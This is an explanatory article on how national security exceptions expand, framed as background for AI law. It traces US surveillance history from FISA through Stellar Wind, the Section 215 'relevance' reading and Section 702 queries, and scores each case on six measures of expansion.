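# How national security exceptions to AI restrictions tend to expand

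## What is a national security exception, and what counts as expanding one?

A national security exception is a provision that exempts national security work, fully or under certain conditions, from a rule that would otherwise apply. Many kinds of law contain such exceptions, including laws on wiretapping, personal data and, in the past few years, artificial intelligence. For example, a detective who wants to listen to a suspect's calls usually needs a judge's permission, while an intelligence officer listening to a foreign embassy may need only a senior official's sworn approval.

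AI laws are too new to show how their exceptions change over decades. Surveillance law is old enough, and in the United States, lawsuits, congressional inquiries and declassified documents have made an unusual amount of it public. Most of what is known about how security exceptions change over time comes from that record.

### Why lawmakers exempt security work, and how

The case for an exemption rests partly on secrecy. A spy who learns of a wiretap stops talking, and each extra person who handles the paperwork could give it away. Another argument is speed. *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information*, a 2006 Congressional Research Service analysis, describes some commentators' view that ordinary wiretap procedures are too cumbersome and slow for work against terrorism. Many threats are also foreign. Watching other governments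 is part of diplomacy and war, where the executive has the most freedom, and Congress has largely left surveillance overseas to the executive's own rules.

Lawmakers can write an exception in four forms. A scope exclusion places an activity outside a law, so none of the law's safeguards apply to it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A conditional permission keeps an activity under the law but allows a restricted act for listed purposes and under stated safeguards. For example, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) lets the Attorney General approve a tap without a judge for up to a year if only foreign governments use the tapped lines and the Attorney General swears that the tap is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

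A waiver is an official's decision to set a rule aside in a particular case. FISA normally bars agents from keeping an American's conversation caught on such a line for more than 24 hours, but the Attorney General can lift that limit after finding a threat of death or serious injury. Finally, lawmakers can create a separate security regime with its own rules and procedures. FISA is such a regime, since intelligence agencies apply to a special court and meet a different legal test from the police.

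The form of an exception affects how easily outsiders can tell whether it has grown. An Attorney General who uses FISA's conditional permission must send the court a sealed copy of the certificate and report the accompanying privacy procedures to Congress's intelligence committees. An agency that relies on a scope exclusion does not have to provide such records under the law that excludes it, because that law does not apply to it.

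### The origin of FISA

For decades US presidents decided for themselves when to allow wiretapping for national security. President Franklin Roosevelt authorised it in May 1940 for matters "involving the defense of the nation". In July 1946 Attorney General Tom Clark advised President Truman that wiretaps were necessary "in cases vitally affecting the domestic security", a phrase that could cover Americans with no foreign connection. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted this history in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), known as the Keith case after the trial judge, and thought it questionable whether Roosevelt had meant to cover purely domestic subversion. Until then, neither Congress nor the Court had ruled on the matter.

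In 1967 the Supreme Court decided that the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional bar on unreasonable searches, protects telephone conversations, but it left open how this applied to national security cases. In 1968 Congress responded with a law, usually called Title III, requiring investigators to get a court order for a wiretap. Its drafters added a proviso that nothing in the law would "limit the constitutional power of the President" to guard against foreign attack, to obtain essential foreign intelligence, or to protect the government from overthrow or any other "clear and present danger".

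The Court interpreted the proviso in a case about a bombing. Prosecutors had charged a man named Plamondon with dynamiting a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Attorney General John Mitchell acknowledged that agents had overheard Plamondon on wiretaps that Mitchell had approved without a judge's authorization. The government argued that the proviso exempted national security surveillance from the warrant rule. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the Court, disagreed. He noted that Congress had introduced the law's actual exceptions with the words "It shall not be unlawful", which the proviso lacked. One senator had said of the president during the debate, "We certainly do not grant him a thing." The proviso was a disclaimer that left the president with whatever powers the Constitution gave him.

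The government then asked for an exemption from the Fourth Amendment itself. Its lawyers argued that intelligence gathering differs from criminal investigation, that judges lack the knowledge to assess security threats, and that telling a judge also means telling a clerk, a stenographer and perhaps a bailiff, who might leak the information. The Court answered that federal judges regularly handle difficult subjects, and that if officials cannot explain a threat to a judge, there is reason to doubt they have good cause for the wiretap. It added that judges already kept secrets in espionage cases and that the government could supply the clerks. The Court also found review after the fact inadequate, because it would never reach wiretaps that led to no prosecution.

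The Court held, with no justice dissenting, that domestic security wiretaps require a judge's prior approval. Powell worried that the vagueness of "domestic security" would tempt the government to watch political opponents. Justice William Douglas cited figures from Senator Edward Kennedy showing that warrantless devices ran for an average of 78 to 209 days each, compared with 13 days for devices under court order.

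The ruling was narrow. The Court expressed no opinion on surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, and it suggested that Congress might write different standards for security cases, perhaps with warrant applications going to a specially designated court. Lower courts then disagreed about whether foreign intelligence surveillance required a warrant. According to the Congressional Research Service, several federal appeals courts accepted warrantless wiretaps for that purpose, while some judges in Washington thought any warrantless electronic surveillance was unconstitutional outside an emergency.

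Meanwhile a Senate committee led by Frank Church was investigating the intelligence agencies. Its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters between 1953 and 1973, and that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at its headquarters. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams through a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies. Programmes with limited aims, such as catching spies, had grown to cover lawful political activity. One witness, who had coordinated a 1970 effort to win the agencies wider authority, described how attention could move from "the kid with a bomb" to one with a picket sign, and then to one with the wrong bumper sticker.

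The committee went looking for abuse, so its cases are not a fair sample of security programmes, and it credited some intelligence work with preventing bombings. Statutes seldom described the activities it examined, so its files are strong evidence of how security powers grow without written limits, but weaker evidence about limits written by a legislature.

Congress wrote such limits in 1978. Under the final text, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978), a court of seven federal judges would hear the government's applications in secret. Officials had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, whereas Title III required probable cause of a crime. They could not label an American an agent solely for activities protected by the First Amendment. Congress also repealed the 1968 proviso and made the new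 procedures, together with Title III, the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance as the act defined it. An official who deliberately bypassed the statute risked five years in prison.

The new law left several exceptions in place. Besides the certificate for foreign governments' lines, the president kept the power to order surveillance without court approval for fifteen days after a declaration of war. Congress also defined "electronic surveillance" to exclude the NSA's international interception as the agency then carried it out, so the law's reach depended heavily on who interpreted that definition.

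### Who decides what an exception means

A lawyer inside the agency that wants to act is usually the first to interpret a national security exception, and for most questions the agency's answer is final. Harder questions can go to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions bind the executive branch and may stay secret. Both sets of lawyers ultimately serve the same president as the officials they advise.

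The FISA Court is outside that chain of command. The Chief Justice picks its members, currently eleven, from sitting federal judges for terms of up to seven years. They normally hear only the government's side, and the 1978 Act allowed appeals only when an application was denied. Since 2008 they have also reviewed the yearly certifications under Section 702, which permits surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual court orders. But if agency lawyers conclude that an activity falls outside FISA's definitions, they file no application, and the court may never learn of it.

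Other bodies mostly review what agencies have already done. Inspectors general work inside departments and agencies, where they audit programmes, investigate complaints and report to both the agency head and Congress. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a small federal agency, reviews counterterrorism programmes. It can publish findings and recommend changes but cannot order any. The House and Senate intelligence committees receive classified briefings, and FISA requires the Attorney General to inform them fully every six months about surveillance under the Act. The committees can propose new laws or funding cuts, but they rely on the agencies for much of their information.

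### Six measures of expansion

An exception expands when it covers something it did not cover before. It can extend to new purposes, people, data or tools, give more agencies access, or last longer, and any of these changes can happen without the others. Markus Naarttijärvi, who studied Swedish legislative papers from 1945 to 2013 for his doctoral thesis, describes several clear examples from Sweden in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

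| Measure | What counts as expansion | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Officials may use the exception for new ends | FISA first required that foreign intelligence be "the purpose" of a tap; since 2001 "a significant purpose" has been enough | Congressional Research Service |
| People covered | New groups come within reach | A 1970s Swedish act allowed preventive phone taps on foreigners subject to deportation, usually three or fewer a year; a 2007 act extended preventive surveillance to other people suspected of planning serious crimes | Verfassungsblog |
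| Data | Agencies may take or search new kinds of information | A 2012 Swedish act opened historical call records and the past locations of phones to police intelligence work | Verfassungsblog |
| Tools | New techniques operate under old wording | Metadata (data about a communication, without its content) once meant numbers dialled from a landline and now includes a phone's location minute by minute | Verfassungsblog |
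| Agencies with access | More bodies may use the power or its results | Sweden kept its police and security service from directing signals intelligence in 2008 and let them do so from 2013 | Verfassungsblog |
| Duration | The power, or one use of it, lasts longer | The FBI investigated the civil rights group NAACP for over 25 years, although a first-year report had found that it tended to avoid Communist activities | Church Committee |

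Weaker safeguards do not fit neatly into this scheme. Naarttijärvi uses the term "safeguard rollbacks" for cases where the aim of a power stays much the same but the protections around it weaken. Some rollbacks change who is covered. In 2015, for example, Sweden lowered the threshold for preventive surveillance, which exposed more people to it. But approval can also move from a judge to the agency itself without changing any of the six measures, so an account of an exception's growth has to record such changes separately.

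Using an exception more often is also different from expanding it. The FISA Court approved 319 applications in 1980, the first full year of the law, and 549 in 1983, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The statutory test had not changed, and the 72% rise alone is no evidence that the exception had widened. It might be a reason to look, because approvals would also rise if government lawyers or judges began to read "agent of a foreign power" more generously, and only their legal reasoning would show whether they had. An exception can also expand without heavier use, if an agency gains a sweeping new power but hardly uses it.

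### Function creep

Writers on technology call gradual expansion "function creep". Hundreds of publications use the term each year, but *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) was the first paper on the concept itself. It defines function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The change has to be one of kind, so a database that only gains more of the same records doesn't qualify. It also has to pass without much notice, because each step looks like a small extension of the last. Koops argues that this lack of notice separates creep from innovation. People object to the new function, and also to the fact that nobody acknowledged it as new and opened it to debate.

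The term often carries a further condition that is not part of that formal definition. A digital-ethics glossary entry, *function creep*, applies the term where a system's purposes expand in a way that people would not have accepted at launch. This condition is useful because it can sometimes be tested against evidence from the time of adoption. In 1988 a Swedish parliamentary committee considered extending the deportation-related phone taps to citizens and other foreigners and declared further exceptions "out of the question". When the government extended preventive surveillance in 2007, it presented the change as no significant departure from existing rules. The Swedish case meets both conditions unusually clearly.

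Expansion is a broader idea than function creep, which happens imperceptibly. If a legislature openly debates and amends a law to cover more people, the exception has expanded, but not through function creep. Function creep also excludes cases where a system keeps its official purpose but shifts towards one of its functions, say from supporting claimants to controlling them. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a paper on government AI, calls this "drift".

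An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, objects, more basically, that talk of "creep" treats repurposing as a lapse, when the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. That seems right for software that can summarise both contracts and intercepted messages. A wiretap's design partly limits what an agency can do with it, but the limits on a general-purpose AI system depend far more on the wording of the exception and the people who interpret it.

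## How did secret legal opinions stretch US surveillance law after 2001?

After September 11, 2001, government lawyers and judges secretly widened American surveillance powers. In 2001, a lawyer at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) could not stop a wartime president from ordering wiretaps without a judge's approval. In 2004 and 2006, FISA Court judges accepted that records about vast numbers of people with no link to terrorism, including phone records, could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations. Newspapers revealed the wiretaps in December 2005 and the collection of phone records in June 2013.

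### One lawyer's reading of FISA

Shortly after the September 11 attacks, CIA director George Tenet asked NSA Director Michael Hayden on behalf of the White House whether the NSA could do more against terrorism. Hayden replied that it could not under existing law. He then listed what would be useful and technically feasible if he had greater authority. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies whom Congress ordered to investigate, describes that list as the basis of the programme.

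President George W. Bush signed the order creating the President's Surveillance Program in October 2001. It allowed the NSA to intercept calls and emails entering or leaving the United States without a court order, if there was a reasonable basis to think one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. It also allowed bulk collection of metadata about phone calls and internet messages. The government did not officially describe this collection until 2013, so the 2009 report contained little about it. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) released a fuller version in 2015, after The New York Times sued for it. DOJ OIG's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2016) includes further passages and the programme's code name, Stellar Wind.

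FISA seemed to forbid the wiretaps because it and Title III were the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance, and its wartime exception lasted only fifteen days. John Yoo, a deputy assistant attorney general at the Office of Legal Counsel, argued otherwise in an opinion dated 2 November 2001, after Bush had already signed the order authorizing the wiretaps.

Yoo argued that the president's constitutional power to defend the nation included searches without a warrant. He reasoned that a law removing this power would be unconstitutional, so lawyers should read FISA as restricting it only if Congress had clearly said so, which in his view it had not. He concluded that FISA was a "safe harbor". In his view, a president who followed it could be sure of acting lawfully, but one who bypassed it to protect national security broke no law. In effect, this reading excluded national security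 surveillance from FISA's scope, although Congress had written no such exclusion.

The Fourth Amendment still protected Americans at home, and Yoo offered several arguments for avoiding its limits. Officials may search people at the border without a warrant, and he treated an international call like a border crossing. He also cited Supreme Court decisions that allowed drug tests and roadside checks for drunk drivers, where a special need beyond ordinary policing makes warrants impractical. He argued that no need was more compelling than the security of the nation. DOJ OIG notes that he also saw a practical problem with the FISA Court, because applications had to describe the places under surveillance.

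Yoo did not mention FISA's fifteen-day wartime exception. His successors at the OLC thought this a serious gap, because Congress would have had little reason to write the exception unless it expected the rest of the act to apply in wartime. He also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a leading case on what a president may do against the will of Congress, in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

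### Who could read the opinions

Bush personally decided who, outside the staff running the programme, could know about it. Yoo was the only OLC lawyer with access until he left the Justice Department in May 2003. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, never had access and learned from press reports that Yoo had worked on the programme. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the order's legality on the day he first heard of it. He later unsuccessfully asked the White House to give his deputy and his chief of staff access.

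OLC lawyers normally review each other's opinions closely. According to the inspectors general, officials skipped this step for Yoo's memos, and the Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate". No law required the attorney general's signature, but it still assured Hayden that the programme was legal, and White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales thought it would reassure the private companies helping the NSA.

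Few people outside the executive branch knew of the programme either. On the FISA Court, only the presiding judge knew, starting in January 2002. Hayden and other officials briefed a few members of Congress 17 times before the press reports of December 2005. EPIC, a privacy group, requested the legal opinions that same month, but the government refused to hand over many of the key documents. In January 2009 the OLC stated that Yoo's claim about FISA lacking a clear statement was "not supported by convincing reasoning". EPIC's *Inspector Generals Release Report on President's Surveillance Program* (2009) recounts that the Attorney General released several related memos that March.

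Yoo, Ashcroft and David Addington, the vice president's counsel, did not give interviews to the inspectors general. The record therefore shows what Yoo wrote, but not how he came to answer directly to the White House or how hard Ashcroft pressed for a second opinion.

### The 2004 revolt

After Yoo left, Patrick Philbin became Ashcroft's adviser on the programme. He persuaded Addington to give access to Jack Goldsmith, who took over the OLC in October 2003. Goldsmith and Philbin objected to Yoo's reasoning. They also found that he had described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so even a reader who accepted his legal arguments could not be sure that they covered what the agency was doing.

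Goldsmith and Philbin tried a narrower argument. Shortly after the attacks, Congress had authorised "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible, and they read this as permission to intercept the enemy's communications in wartime. That reading could support targeted wiretaps on al-Qaeda, but not some of the programme's other activities, which officials still refused to name in 2009. A leaked NSA draft, described in the Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet 'metadata' logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft*, suggests that the dispute was over bulk internet metadata.

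On 4 March 2004, a week before the current authorization expired, Ashcroft went into hospital with pancreatitis, and his deputy James Comey became acting attorney general. Comey refused to certify the renewal. On the evening of 10 March, Gonzales and the president's chief of staff, Andrew Card, brought the document to Ashcroft's bedside. Ashcroft restated the legal objections, said that he was not the attorney general, and pointed to Comey. Bush signed the renewal anyway the next morning, and Gonzales certified it in place of the Justice Department.

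In the new authorization, Bush explicitly asserted that his powers as commander-in-chief overrode any conflicting law, including FISA. The authorization also stated that the attorney general had approved the same activities all along, a line the White House dropped after Ashcroft called it "inappropriate". According to the ABA Journal's *Justice officials threatened mass resignation over retroactive approval of NSA program*, Bush was trying to retroactively approve the bulk collection of metadata about Americans' purely domestic calls and emails.

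Comey, Goldsmith and FBI Director Robert Mueller drafted resignation letters. Comey and Mueller each spoke with Bush on 12 March, and five days later Bush ended the activities that the department could not support, including bulk collection of internet metadata. Government lawyers had narrowed a secret exception, but only after new staff found the problem, more than two years after the programme began, and officials threatened to resign. The threat was necessary because Gonzales had told Comey on 16 March that the president's reading of the law was final for the whole executive branch.

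### Disclosure, and a broader law

The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretaps in December 2005. Bush confirmed them under the name Terrorist Surveillance Program, and the Justice Department published a defence based on the authorisation of force. Officials then moved the wiretaps under FISA Court orders, and Bush's last authorisation expired on 1 February 2007.

Congress responded with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. Section 702 of the act lets the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad from inside the United States. Gathering foreign intelligence must be a significant purpose of the surveillance, but its targets need no link to al-Qaeda. The inspectors general judged this authority broader than the one Bush had claimed for the wiretaps. Disclosure ended the claim that FISA did not bind the president, but Congress wrote much of the practice into FISA.

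The programme's value is hard to measure. Hayden called it successful, and other intelligence officials said it closed a gap between foreign and domestic coverage. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the programme had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The CIA never set up a procedure to assess how useful the information was.

### How all call records became "relevant"

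The government took the metadata to the FISA Court under a different law, beginning with the one on pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials but not the conversation. By 2004 that law also covered the addressing information on emails. It required that the information be relevant to an ongoing investigation, and the government argued that this allowed the court to let the NSA collect internet metadata in bulk.

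Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, then the court's presiding judge, agreed in July 2004, four months after the Justice Department had forced Bush to stop the same kind of collection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) sets out her reasoning. She called it an "exceptionally broad form of collection" and accepted that only a very small percentage of the data would bear directly on an investigation. She held that the data was still relevant because the NSA needed the large collection to pick out the few terrorist messages in it. She deferred to senior security officials on whether this would work.

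Her order allowed the NSA to collect only from communications channels that were relatively likely to carry messages of interest. Analysts could search the data only for accounts they reasonably suspected of a link to a target, and could follow a chain of contacts for up to two steps, or "hops".

Telephone companies had been giving the NSA call records at the president's request, but the press reports of December 2005 made them worry about their legal position. By early 2006, USA Today reporters were also investigating the call records. The government therefore looked for a law under which a court could compel the companies to cooperate and chose the business records provision of FISA.

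Congress had already loosened that provision. The 1998 version let the FBI seek records from only four types of business, such as vehicle rental firms, and required specific facts suggesting that the person was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 extended it to "any tangible things" from anyone, and the FBI needed only to state that it wanted them for an authorised investigation. In March 2006, after a long public debate, Congress added a requirement that the government show reasonable grounds to believe that the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Government lawyers were already planning to use this law as the legal basis for the call records programme, but the programme was classified, so the public debate did not cover it.

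The lawyers filed their application in May 2006 and described the 2004 decision as "ground breaking and innovative". They argued that terrorists use telephones, so their calls are among the billions in the companies' records, but nobody knows in advance which ones. They said the NSA could find those calls by starting from a suspicious number and tracing its contacts, but only if the database already held everyone's calls. The lawyers concluded that the whole set was necessary to the investigation and therefore relevant to it.

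The government's legal memorandum was dated 23 May, and Judge Malcolm Howard signed the order the next day. The ten-page order directed phone companies to hand over all their call records every day. It repeated the findings the statute required but gave no reasons for them. No FISA Court judge wrote an opinion explaining the phone programme until August 2013, after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders to The Guardian.

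The 2006 order went further than Kollar-Kotelly's. It dropped the restriction to promising channels and collected records of nearly all calls, most of them domestic, from the companies involved. It also let analysts follow contacts for three hops instead of two, which the government justified by saying that telephones, unlike email accounts, do not receive large amounts of spam. The government's memorandum did not discuss that Section 215 provided for the FBI, not the NSA, to receive the records. It also did not mention a separate law on electronic communications that allowed phone companies to give the government customer records only in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders.

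### The arguments over "relevant"

In August 2013 the Obama administration defended the programme in a public white paper, arguing that "relevant" had a special meaning in law, which Congress had adopted when it used the word. In lawsuits and grand jury investigations, courts allow demands for large sets of documents even though few of them will matter, and sometimes for a whole database, if searching all of it is the only way to find the important ones. Supporters also pointed out that Congress had twice extended Section 215 while the programme was running, which could imply that it approved of the court's interpretation.

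The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the cases the government cited and found that in each one the facts of a particular investigation limited the request. An investigator who suspects a doctor of fraud may demand all of that doctor's files, even if most turn out to be irrelevant, but the suspicion explains why the investigator wants those files and not another doctor's. The phone programme had no such limit, since the government wanted every record on the grounds that terrorists use phones.

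The Board also called the necessity argument circular, because a tool designed to search everything would make everything relevant. Terrorists send emails, open bank accounts, book hotel rooms and borrow library books, so the same reasoning would justify collecting all of those records once the government had software to sort them, leaving technical capacity as the only limit. On the renewals, the Board replied that Congress cannot be presumed to have adopted a reading that contradicts the plain text, and that the public had no way of knowing about this reading.

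The Board also found that the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that Section 215 did not allow orders for records that did not yet exist. Two of its five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with its conclusion that the programme was unlawful.

### What one search could reach

The programme's main safeguard was that one of 22 designated NSA officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a phone number was associated with a terrorist group before an analyst could search for it. But the search also returned the records of people whom nobody suspected.

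The Board illustrated this with a calculation. If the suspicious number has 75 contacts, and each of those has 75 new contacts, two hops reach 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers. A third hop reaches 5,625 × 75 = 421,875. The calculation assumes that no contacts overlap. Friends and colleagues often call the same people, so a real search would probably reach fewer numbers, though a busy number such as a pharmacy's would have far more than 75 contacts.

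The NSA searched for slightly fewer than 300 phone numbers in 2012. If each search reached over 400,000 numbers, together they would have reached more than 120 million, ignoring overlap. In late 2012 the FISA Court allowed the NSA to run these searches automatically and keep the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search that database for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspecting the person whose records they looked up, and the court's orders did not require a log of their searches.

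### The violations of 2009

In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers attending an NSA briefing realised that the agency was breaking the court's rules. A system called the "alert list" automatically compared each day's incoming phone records with nearly 18,000 numbers that interested analysts, fewer than 2,000 of which had passed the suspicion test. The NSA had built the system under Stellar Wind, before the court's rules existed, and kept using it afterwards.

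The agency said that the court's restrictions applied to "archived" data, and that it had not considered records archived while they were still on their way into its databases. This too was a secret reinterpretation, made by the agency that was supposed to follow the rules. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the explanation "strains credulity", because it would have made the suspicion test optional.

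Other violations came to light in the same period. Thirty-one analysts had searched the phone records within five days in April 2008 without realising it. Two others later searched them using 280 foreign numbers that had not passed the test. In June 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had put search results, including information about Americans, into a database open to other intelligence agencies. Hayden's successor, Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. The Board saw no evidence of bad faith and blamed the programme's technical complexity and vast scope.

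Walton wrote in March 2009 that he no longer had confidence that the government was doing its utmost to comply. He let the collection continue because officials had repeatedly told him it was vital to national security, but he required the court's approval for each number that analysts wanted to search. He lifted that requirement in September, after the NSA had reviewed its systems and accepted more detailed rules. Between then and late 2013, the government reported ten more types of violation, nearly all isolated.

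### Was the programme vital?

Bulk collection had advantages in theory. The NSA could look up a suspect's contacts almost at once, while a request to a phone company could take days. The NSA kept records for five years, but the companies had to keep theirs for only 18 months. Tracing contacts several steps out might also show that two suspects shared a contact whom investigators would otherwise have ignored.

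The Board examined whether these advantages had mattered in practice by studying the twelve cases in which intelligence officials said Section 215 records had contributed to a success. In five, the records had mainly helped to show that a foreign plot or suspect had no American connection. In most of the others, they supplied details that the FBI had also obtained independently. The Board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation involving a threat to the United States, and knew of none in which it had directly helped to discover or disrupt a plot.

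Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had discovered it by reading emails between one of the plotters, Najibullah Zazi, and an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The phone records only supplied a number for one of his associates, whom the FBI already knew about. The strongest case was that of Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who was convicted in 2013 of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. An NSA tip about an indirect link between his phone and a number in Somalia led the FBI to reopen an old investigation of him. He had not planned any attack, and the Board thought that the FBI might well have found him anyway.

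Defenders of the programme also argued that it could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, who called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. But the NSA was already monitoring the safe house, and the Board argued that the government could have asked phone companies for calls to its number without collecting everyone's records. The CIA knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa but did not tell the FBI.

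The Board cautioned that intelligence work is cumulative and that a useful tool may never be the one that stops an attack. But the FISA Court had let the programme continue because officials called it vital, and after seven years they could point to few results. The NSA had already ended the internet version after concluding that it had limited value.

### The end of bulk collection

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued over the phone programme soon after Snowden's leak. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in December 2013, accepting the government's argument that the full set of records was relevant because it let the NSA search comprehensively. On 7 May 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that ruling.

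In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015), Judge Lynch wrote for the court that the government was claiming records were relevant because the NSA might use them "at some unknown time in the future" (quoted in Steptoe's *Second Circuit Declares NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful*). The judges held that Congress had not authorised the NSA's bulk collection of phone data. They did not decide whether the programme also violated the Constitution, and they declined to halt it immediately because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks. Judge Robert Sack, concurring, pointed out that Congress could in effect overrule the decision by passing a new law.

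Instead Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June 2015, which banned bulk collection under both Section 215 and the pen register law. The phone companies now kept the records, and the government needed the FISA Court's approval to request those linked to a specific term, such as a phone number. Analysts could follow contacts for only two hops, which in the Board's example would reduce a search from about 420,000 numbers to 5,625. The act also required the government to publish significant FISA Court opinions, in declassified form where possible.

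Lynch wrote in a later opinion that Congress had endorsed the court's understanding of "relevance". *The Second Circuit Attempts to Reassert Its Non-Definition of Relevant* (2015), a post by emptywheel on a national security blog, was skeptical. The judges had ruled out one meaning of the word without defining its limits, so the lasting restriction came from the new requirement to name a specific term.

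The replacement programme lasted about three years. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had gathered under the new law, because phone companies had sent some it had no authority to receive. It stopped using the programme in early 2019. That August, Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats told senators that the agency had made that decision after weighing the programme's intelligence value against its costs and compliance problems. Coats still asked Congress to renew the power permanently, in case it proved useful later. Congress let it expire in March 2020.

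### Scoring the two programmes

Both programmes expanded on nearly all of the six measures.

| Measure | Stellar Wind, 2001–2007 | Bulk call records under Section 215, 2006–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | No expansion: terrorism only, a narrower aim than FISA's | Slight: collection was for terrorism cases, but analysts could search stored results for any valid foreign intelligence purpose |
| People covered | Yes: Americans in contact with suspected al-Qaeda members, without a warrant, and people under no suspicion through metadata | Yes: nearly everyone who made a phone call in the United States |
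| Data | Yes: phone and internet metadata in bulk | Yes: from records about a suspected foreign agent to all call records |
| Tools | Yes: automatic scanning of incoming phone records | Yes: chains of contacts over three hops, automated from 2012 |
| Agencies with access | Yes: the NSA intercepted calls inside the country without court orders and passed leads to the FBI and CIA | Yes: the NSA collected records under a law written for the FBI |
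| Duration | Yes: emergency orders of about 45 days, renewed for over five years | Yes: orders of about 90 days, renewed for over nine years |

Officials mostly kept to counterterrorism as the purpose of surveillance, but they used that purpose to justify surveilling more people and collecting more data. A rule that limited only the purpose of surveillance would have stopped very little of this expansion.

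The table leaves out changes in safeguards. Bush's order removed judges from the process. The FISA Court orders brought them back and required suspicion before a search, so analysts had less freedom after 2006 than before, at least on paper. The court's approval also gave the collection a firmer legal basis than the president's order had, and the collection continued for years after Bush left office.

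The relevance reading fits Koops's definition of function creep better than Stellar Wind, which does not meet it because it came from a single presidential order and changed the law's effect all at once. The relevance reading expanded from one telephone's dialled numbers to internet traffic on selected channels, then to nearly every call in the country, and the government presented each request as consistent with the last. Its lawyers acknowledged in a classified brief that the 2004 decision had broken new ground.

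## How did a law aimed at foreigners become a way to search Americans' messages?

Section 702 surveillance targets foreigners abroad, but some of them write to Americans, so intelligence agencies collect many Americans' messages too. Analysts can later search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant. In the twelve months to November 2021, the FBI searched them using more than 2.9 million names, phone numbers, email addresses and other terms linked to Americans. Judges secretly approved some of the steps that led to these searches, and Congress publicly approved others. However, two parts of the programme have shrunk.

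### How the surveillance works

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, certify to the FISA Court what kinds of foreign intelligence they want to collect. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the director's office (ODNI) lists the approved subjects as foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The court also reviews the agencies' rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching stored data, but it does not approve individual targets.

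An NSA analyst then picks a target. The target must be a foreigner who appears to be outside the United States and is likely to have, receive or send information on a certified subject. The analyst does not have to suspect the target of wrongdoing, so an official in a foreign trade ministry could qualify. The analyst records why the target qualifies and enters an identifier the target uses, such as an email address. The government then orders an American company, such as an email provider, to hand over the target's messages.

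The number of targets rose 30%, from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. The government used the power more, though the law did not necessarily allow more than before.

Suppose the target is an engineer in Istanbul with a cousin in Ohio. When they email each other, the government gets both sides, and lawyers call the capture of the cousin's side incidental collection. The law forbids agencies to target the cousin, or to target the engineer in order to reach the cousin. But it lets them keep the cousin's emails, and the FBI can generally hold messages that nobody has reviewed until five years after the certification that authorized their collection expires.

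The FBI receives only messages from targets relevant to its open national security investigations, about 3% of all targets (roughly 10,600) in 2025. The NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center hold their own data, and each agency can search only its own.

### From storing Americans' messages to searching for them

A query is a search of this stored data, such as a search for the cousin's email address. The 2008 law did not mention queries. At first the NSA's procedures barred analysts from searching Section 702 data for Americans, but in October 2011 the FISA Court approved new procedures that lifted the ban. Agencies still could not target Americans for collection, but analysts could now search for them in data the NSA had already collected. The public learned of the change in August 2013 from a document Edward Snowden leaked.

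The FBI is both an intelligence agency and a police force, and the FISA Court let its agents search Section 702 data for evidence of any crime as well as for foreign intelligence. ODNI cites the court's opinions of April 2009 and November 2015 for this. Congress had passed Section 702 for foreign intelligence, but agents could use it to look for evidence in ordinary cases without the usual warrant.

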